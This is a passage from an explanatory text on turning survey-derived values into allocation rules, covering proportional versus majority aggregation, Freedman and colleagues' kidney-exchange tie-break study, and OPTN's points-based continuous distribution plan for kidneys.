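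Taking turns and following the angular mean can produce the same average agreement while selecting different alternatives. If the majority in the example with large and small organisations decides 60 per cent of cases and the minority 40 per cent, the majority agrees with 62 per cent of comparisons and the minority with 43 per cent, as they do under the angular mean. With many organisations spread evenly round the circle on the graph, the majority prefers the angular mean's first choice to about 62 per cent of the others and the minority prefers it to about 43 per cent, so it is neither group's favourite. When the groups take turns, each sometimes gets its own first choice.

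### Whether like cases should be treated alike

The main objection to taking turns is that two identical cases can have different outcomes. If the same two pantries compete for similar loads on Monday and Tuesday, the food may go to pantry A on Monday and pantry B on Tuesday because the volunteers won on Monday. The manager of pantry A can't check the result against a published set of weights. The charity would have to show her the record of earlier decisions, including ones that had nothing to do with her pantry.

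How serious this is depends on whether the same recipients will be considered again. A pantry that loses on Monday has another chance on Tuesday, so alternating can be fair to the pantries as well as to the voters. But when a pedestrian is in the path of a car, a single decision can kill her, and it would be hard to justify her death by saying that it was the other group of voters' turn to win. Proportional representation benefits voters, and the planner shouldn't achieve it by treating the people at risk arbitrarily.

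The angular mean avoids this inconsistency because it is a fixed rule, but a consistent rule isn't necessarily fair. A rule that always follows the majority is also consistent, and so is one that gives most of its weight to a feature chosen only because it splits the disputes in the right proportion.

Another objection is that some views should have no influence, however many voters hold them. If 20 per cent of voters want to penalise pantries in immigrant districts, a proportional rule would let them win some disputes they would lose under majority rule. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that moral judgments differ from a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox, which average out close to the true figure. Its example is prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe.

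That example is at least as strong an objection to majority rule as to proportionality. Under either rule, the planner needs to apply its list of forbidden features before it combines anyone's weights. It should also correct factual errors before that step, because a group that is wrong about which pantry has a freezer is not entitled to have that error determine 20 per cent of the decisions.

Proportionality can also give a minority too little influence. If 2 per cent of those surveyed depend on the food and the rest only help to deliver it, a rule that gives each group influence in proportion to its size leaves the people who need the food with almost none. Giving more weight to groups with more at stake would help, if the planner can defend the weights. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle such conflicts alone, and recommend that people with opposing values also have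 a chance to debate their differences.

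## Setting priorities for kidneys

Losing out on a kidney is usually harder to make up for than losing out on donated food, because the patient may die before another kidney becomes available. American researchers and officials have used surveys to set priorities both for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible living donors swap donors, and for the waiting list for kidneys from people who have died. An exchange can look for the swaps that help the most people and use survey answers only to break ties. On the waiting list, the planner has to rank patients for every kidney, so the priorities affect every decision.

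### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Suppose Anna has type A blood and her willing donor has type B. Ben and Carl both have type B blood and type A donors. Anna's donor can give a kidney to either man, and either man's donor can give one to her. Only one of the men can swap with Anna, so the other has to wait.

Computer programs solve much larger versions of this problem for exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Hospitals carry out all the transplants in a swap at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. This usually limits swaps to two, three or four pairs. Committees often give some patients extra weight. In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues described this process as opaque and ad hoc, and tested whether a planner could get the weights from a survey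 instead.

Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 online workers which facts about patients a kidney policy should and shouldn't consider. Age came up 80 times as a fact that should count and 10 times as one that shouldn't. The figures were 53 and 5 for health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for other health problems, and 18 and 5 for having dependants. The researchers kept the first three. The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably increased its count, and people who didn't mention criminal records might still have wanted them to count if asked directly.

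Another 289 online workers then chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a single kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These traits combine into eight profiles. Each worker judged all 28 possible pairs, which produced 8,092 answers. Freedman and colleagues fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers, setting the highest score to 1.

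| Age | Drinking | Other health | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

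The top score is about 360 times the bottom one, but such ratios don't measure how much a patient's life is worth. Nobody had compared saving one patient with saving several, so Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. It then picks the plan with the highest total score among those that help that many patients.

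Suppose Ben is 70 and rarely drank, Carl is 30 and drank heavily, and both are otherwise healthy. Ben scores 0.070 and Carl scores 0.103, so Carl swaps with Anna. Suppose a fourth patient, Dina, can accept a kidney from Ben's donor but not from Carl's, and her donor can give to Anna. A three-way swap would help Anna, Ben and Dina. The program has to choose it because it helps three people instead of two, even though Carl scores higher than Ben.

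### Who gains and loses from the tie-break

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the tie-break and 20 times without. Each proposed match had a 50 per cent chance of falling through, since real matches often fail for medical or practical reasons. Both versions found matches for about 61.7 per cent of pairs. Every profile had roughly the same chance of a match without the tie-break, but with it the three highest-scoring profiles did substantially better and the three lowest-scoring ones substantially worse. Patients with the top profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one.

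Almost all of this effect was on pairs in which the patient had type O blood or the donor had type AB. A type O patient needs a type O kidney, but a type O donor can give to any blood type, so most type O donors can give directly to their own patient and don't need an exchange. Kidneys from type AB donors suit only type AB patients, who can accept any blood type and so seldom need an exchange either. Many hard-to-match pairs therefore compete for a few places, and the tie-break determines who gets them. Other pairs have a good chance of a match whatever their score.

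The same drinking history can therefore keep a type O patient from getting a transplant and make almost no difference to a type A patient. Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted this. Hard-to-match patients with low scores may also repeatedly lose ties while they wait.

Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the profiles in the same order. The results hardly changed, so they concluded that the order of the profiles mattered much more than the size of the gaps between their scores. The gaps can still decide an individual case. If one plan helps the patients ranked first and last, and another helps those ranked second and third, the first plan wins by 1.003 to 0.340 under the original scores, but the second wins by 1.997 to 1.993 under the evenly spaced ones.

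The project remained a demonstration. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange, because ages and illnesses need more than two levels and because patients, donors and hospital staff should take part. Another problem is that both surveys described the waiting list rather than an exchange. People might give different answers about an exchange, where every patient brings a donor whose kidney will help somebody else.

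### From classes to points on the waiting list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors in the United States. Its kidney rules sort patients into ordered classes, for instance by whether they are registered within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. Nobody in a lower class can move ahead of anyone in a higher one, however long they have waited. *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) describes a plan to replace the classes with a points system called continuous distribution. Each patient gets a rating on each attribute, usually between 0 and 1, and the patient's score is the weighted sum of these ratings.

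To set the weights, OPTN consulted people involved in transplantation through the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from comparisons between goals. Participants say which of two goals matters more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. For example, someone might say that urgency matters 3 times as much as waiting time and 9 times as much as being near the donor, and that waiting time matters 3 times as much as being near the donor. One way to find the weights is to multiply the numbers in each row of the table below, take the cube root of each product and scale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

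| | Urgency | Waiting time | Nearness | Cube root of the product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 69% |
| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 23% |
| Nearness | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 8% |

These answers are consistent, because 3 × 3 = 9. If the participant had said that urgency mattered only 5 times as much as nearness, the answers would conflict, and the method would give compromise weights of 64, 26 and 10 per cent.

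The planner can now score patients. The draft kidney plan rated waiting time at 1 after ten years, with no upper limit, and nearness at 0.85 for 250 nautical miles and 0.25 for 500. With the example's weights, three patients would score as follows:

| Patient | Urgent | Years waited | Distance (nautical miles) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | No | 5 | 250 | 11.5 + 6.8 = 18.3 |
| Q | No | 8 | 500 | 18.4 + 2 = 20.4 |
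| R | Yes | 1 | 500 | 69 + 2.3 + 2 = 73.3 |

Q's three extra years of waiting outweigh the longer distance. A rule that put everyone within 250 miles first would rank P ahead of Q even if Q had waited 20 years.

### What the prioritisation exercise found

OPTN ran the kidney exercise online from 27 January to 23 March 2022. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people took part. Professionals from transplant hospitals made up 65 per cent of them, patients 10 per cent and the general public about 1 per cent. Most of the roughly 40 people in the patient group had already received a transplant or were relatives of someone who had, so patients still waiting for a kidney had very little say.

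The exercise compared eight attributes, which again makes 28 pairs. Participants imagined two patients who were identical except that, for example, one was running out of ways to have dialysis and the other had waited 10 to 15 years. Running out of ways to have dialysis ranked highest overall, and living a short drive from the donor hospital ranked lowest. The other attributes were expected survival after the transplant, being biologically hard to match, being under 18, having previously donated an organ, and needing a kidney after a liver transplant.

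A simple average of the answers would mostly reflect the views of hospital professionals, so Larkin also gives results in which six groups have equal weight. But then the handful of members of the public count as much as some 280 hospital professionals. According to OPTN (2022), its lung committee had generally preferred to look at the differences between groups instead of a single weighted average. Those differences were also open to interpretation, since Larkin reported variability between the groups' weights in April, while Larkin and White described the same exercise in August as showing general consistency.

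The format also restricted what participants could say. Someone who thought urgency mattered 9 times as much as each of the other seven attributes, and that those seven mattered equally, would give urgency a weight of 9/16, or 56 per cent. Participants could not say that a patient who will otherwise die should always come first. Some suggested in their comments that such patients should go through a separate exceptions process, while another worried that hospitals could game the category.

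Some pairs of patients could not differ in only one respect. One participant objected to comparing a child with an adult expected to live a long time after the transplant, since a child would normally be expected to do so too. The simulations later gave children both the best possible rating for expected survival and points for being under 18. Designers of a planner that adds up weights from separate comparisons need to check whether it counts the same advantage twice.

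### What existing rules imply

A planner can also infer weights from existing policy by finding those that come closest to reproducing the ranked lists of patients that the old rules produced. OPTN did this for lungs. Farr (2022) reports that nearness accounted for 81 per cent of the resulting score, and that the analytic hierarchy process, which the lung committee used next, gave very different results. In the lung, kidney and pancreas exercises, participants gave nearness the least weight.

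The 81 per cent doesn't necessarily mean that anyone considered distance that important. Suppose a rule ranks patients inside a circle ahead of everyone else, then sorts each group by urgency, rated from 0 to 1. A points score can reproduce this order in every case only if being inside the circle is worth more than the entire range of urgency, so nearness must get over half of the points. Whoever drew the circle may only have wanted to avoid long flights. The inferred weights describe what the rules do, and the difference between them and the weights from the exercise shows how much would change if OPTN followed the participants' views.

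OPTN also commissioned an analysis of this kind for livers, *A Revealed Preference Analysis to Develop a Composite Score* (Wood, Paquin and Tilley, 2023). For kidneys, the committee's first simulation used the current rules as the baseline.

### How weights became candidate policies

The kidney and pancreas committees treated the participants' weights as a guide and did not adopt them automatically. For kidneys, they asked for simulations of five policies:

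1. The current rules.
2. Weights close to those from the exercise, with 10 per cent for transplant outcomes and 10 per cent for nearness.
3. The same weights, but with 40 per cent for transplant outcomes.
4. The same weights, but with 30 per cent for nearness.
5. More weight on nearness for kidneys that are hard to place.

In the third and fourth policies, all the other weights fell in proportion. Raising outcomes from 10 to 40 per cent, for example, cut every other weight by a third. The committees chose some extreme policies so that they could see the effects before refining the weights.

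The committees also had to decide how to rate patients within each attribute, which can matter as much as the weights. The exercise had covered "an extremely (biologically) difficult to match candidate" but not patients who were only fairly difficult to match. The committees chose an exponential curve with a base of 100,000, which is steeper than the lung score's curve with a base of 100. If the curve runs from 0 to 1, a patient whose antibodies rule out 90 per cent of donors gets a rating of about 0.32, compared with 0.63 under the lung version. That patient would therefore get about half as many points for the same weight on the attribute. Patients who can accept almost no donor get close to 1 under either curve.

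Expected survival depended on the kidney as well as the patient. Let e be the patient's percentile for expected survival and k the kidney's percentile for quality, both written as fractions, with low values being better. The rating is

0.5 + 2 × (e − 0.5) × (k − 0.5)

For a very good kidney (k = 0.1), a patient with e = 0.1 gets a rating of 0.82 and one with e = 0.9 gets 0.18. For a poor kidney (k = 0.9), the ratings are reversed. A long time on dialysis earns a patient waiting points, but it also counts towards e, which makes them less likely to get the best kidneys.

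Larkin and White (2023), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, report that the committees received the first simulation results and prepared a second request. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a later program that simulates a year of allocation in about 15 seconds, compared with over six hours for the old one. The researchers simulated 50,000 kidney policies, which would have taken the old program about 34 years running them one at a time. They built a website where committee members could compare the results, and picked out four policies that balanced the objectives differently.

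Few participants could predict how many lives would be saved or lost by raising the weight on nearness from 10 to 15 per cent. With a fast simulator, a planner could instead show them the expected deaths, transplants and travel under several policies and ask which they would accept. The answers would still depend on the accuracy of the simulation, including its assumptions about which kidneys hospitals will turn down.

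### Blame, public opinion and the law

Freedman and colleagues' participants counted heavy drinking against patients more heavily than past cancer. Their answers don't show whether they blamed the drinkers or worried about harm to the new kidney, the two reasons people gave in Keswani and colleagues' interviews. Freedman and colleagues treated cancer as outside a person's control, but skin cancer can result from years of sunbathing.

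To find out whether people want to penalise patients for causing their own illness, a planner could describe two patients who would live equally long after a transplant, one ill because of drinking and the other because of an inherited disease. The survey should also let respondents treat the two equally. If most people still preferred the second patient, prognosis wouldn't explain their choice.

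Even then, the planner would have reasons for caution. Addiction and poverty limit how much control people have over their health, and doctors can't easily measure that control. This complicates the view, held by some people, that it's unfair for someone who looked after their health to miss out on a kidney that goes to someone who didn't. Patients who expected to lose their place because of drinking would also have a reason to lie to their doctors about it.

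None of the attributes in the draft kidney plan penalises past behaviour directly, though the formula for expected survival uses diabetes, which can partly result from diet. One participant in OPTN's exercise wanted to know whether a patient's own behaviour had contributed to their urgency. The plan does reward organ donation, by giving past donors priority if they later need a kidney. A focus group of patients and living donors defended this as reciprocity, and others said it encourages donation. Hospitals can also verify a past donation far more easily than they can judge how much someone is to blame for an illness.

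Larkin and White say that the majority view in the exercise does not bind the committees, because the committees must propose a policy that complies with federal law. Federal rules require sound medical judgement, the best use of donated organs and the avoidance of futile transplants. They also forbid basing allocation on where a patient lives or is registered, except as far as the other requirements make this necessary. Majority support alone therefore couldn't justify reserving kidneys for local patients.

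However, the law requires both good use of organs and fair access to them without specifying how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Larkin and White call this a question of values rather than a clinical one. Freedman and colleagues similarly doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

The committees could cite the exercise when it supports them and ignore it when it doesn't. They could guard against this by publishing the participants' weights next to the final ones, with a reason for each large difference. For instance, if they said they raised the weight on nearness because too many kidneys were going to waste, readers could check that claim against the evidence. A committee that just preferred local patients would have more trouble explaining the change.

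### What went into use

OPTN's board approved the general approach in December 2018, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. The lung score was approved for clinical use on 9 March 2023. Valapour reports that it gives 15 per cent of the weight to candidate biology and 20 per cent to patient access. Stakeholders' views thus contributed to a working policy for lungs, though committees and analysts had a large part in setting the weights.

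The kidney plan did not get past development. By October 2023, the kidney committee was also reviewing data on efficiency and unused kidneys (OPTN, 2023). In the public comments published as OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), some people called the approach promising and more equitable. Others asked whether tiny differences in score meant anything, and one compared the approach to an earlier allocation model that the transplant community had rejected.

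OPTN (2025) listed the kidney project as "paused" on 28 July 2025 and again in November, and left it off the kidney committee's agenda for 15 December. Kidneys were therefore still allocated under the class-based rules at the end of 2025. These records end in 2025, so they don't show whether work on the points system resumed in 2026.
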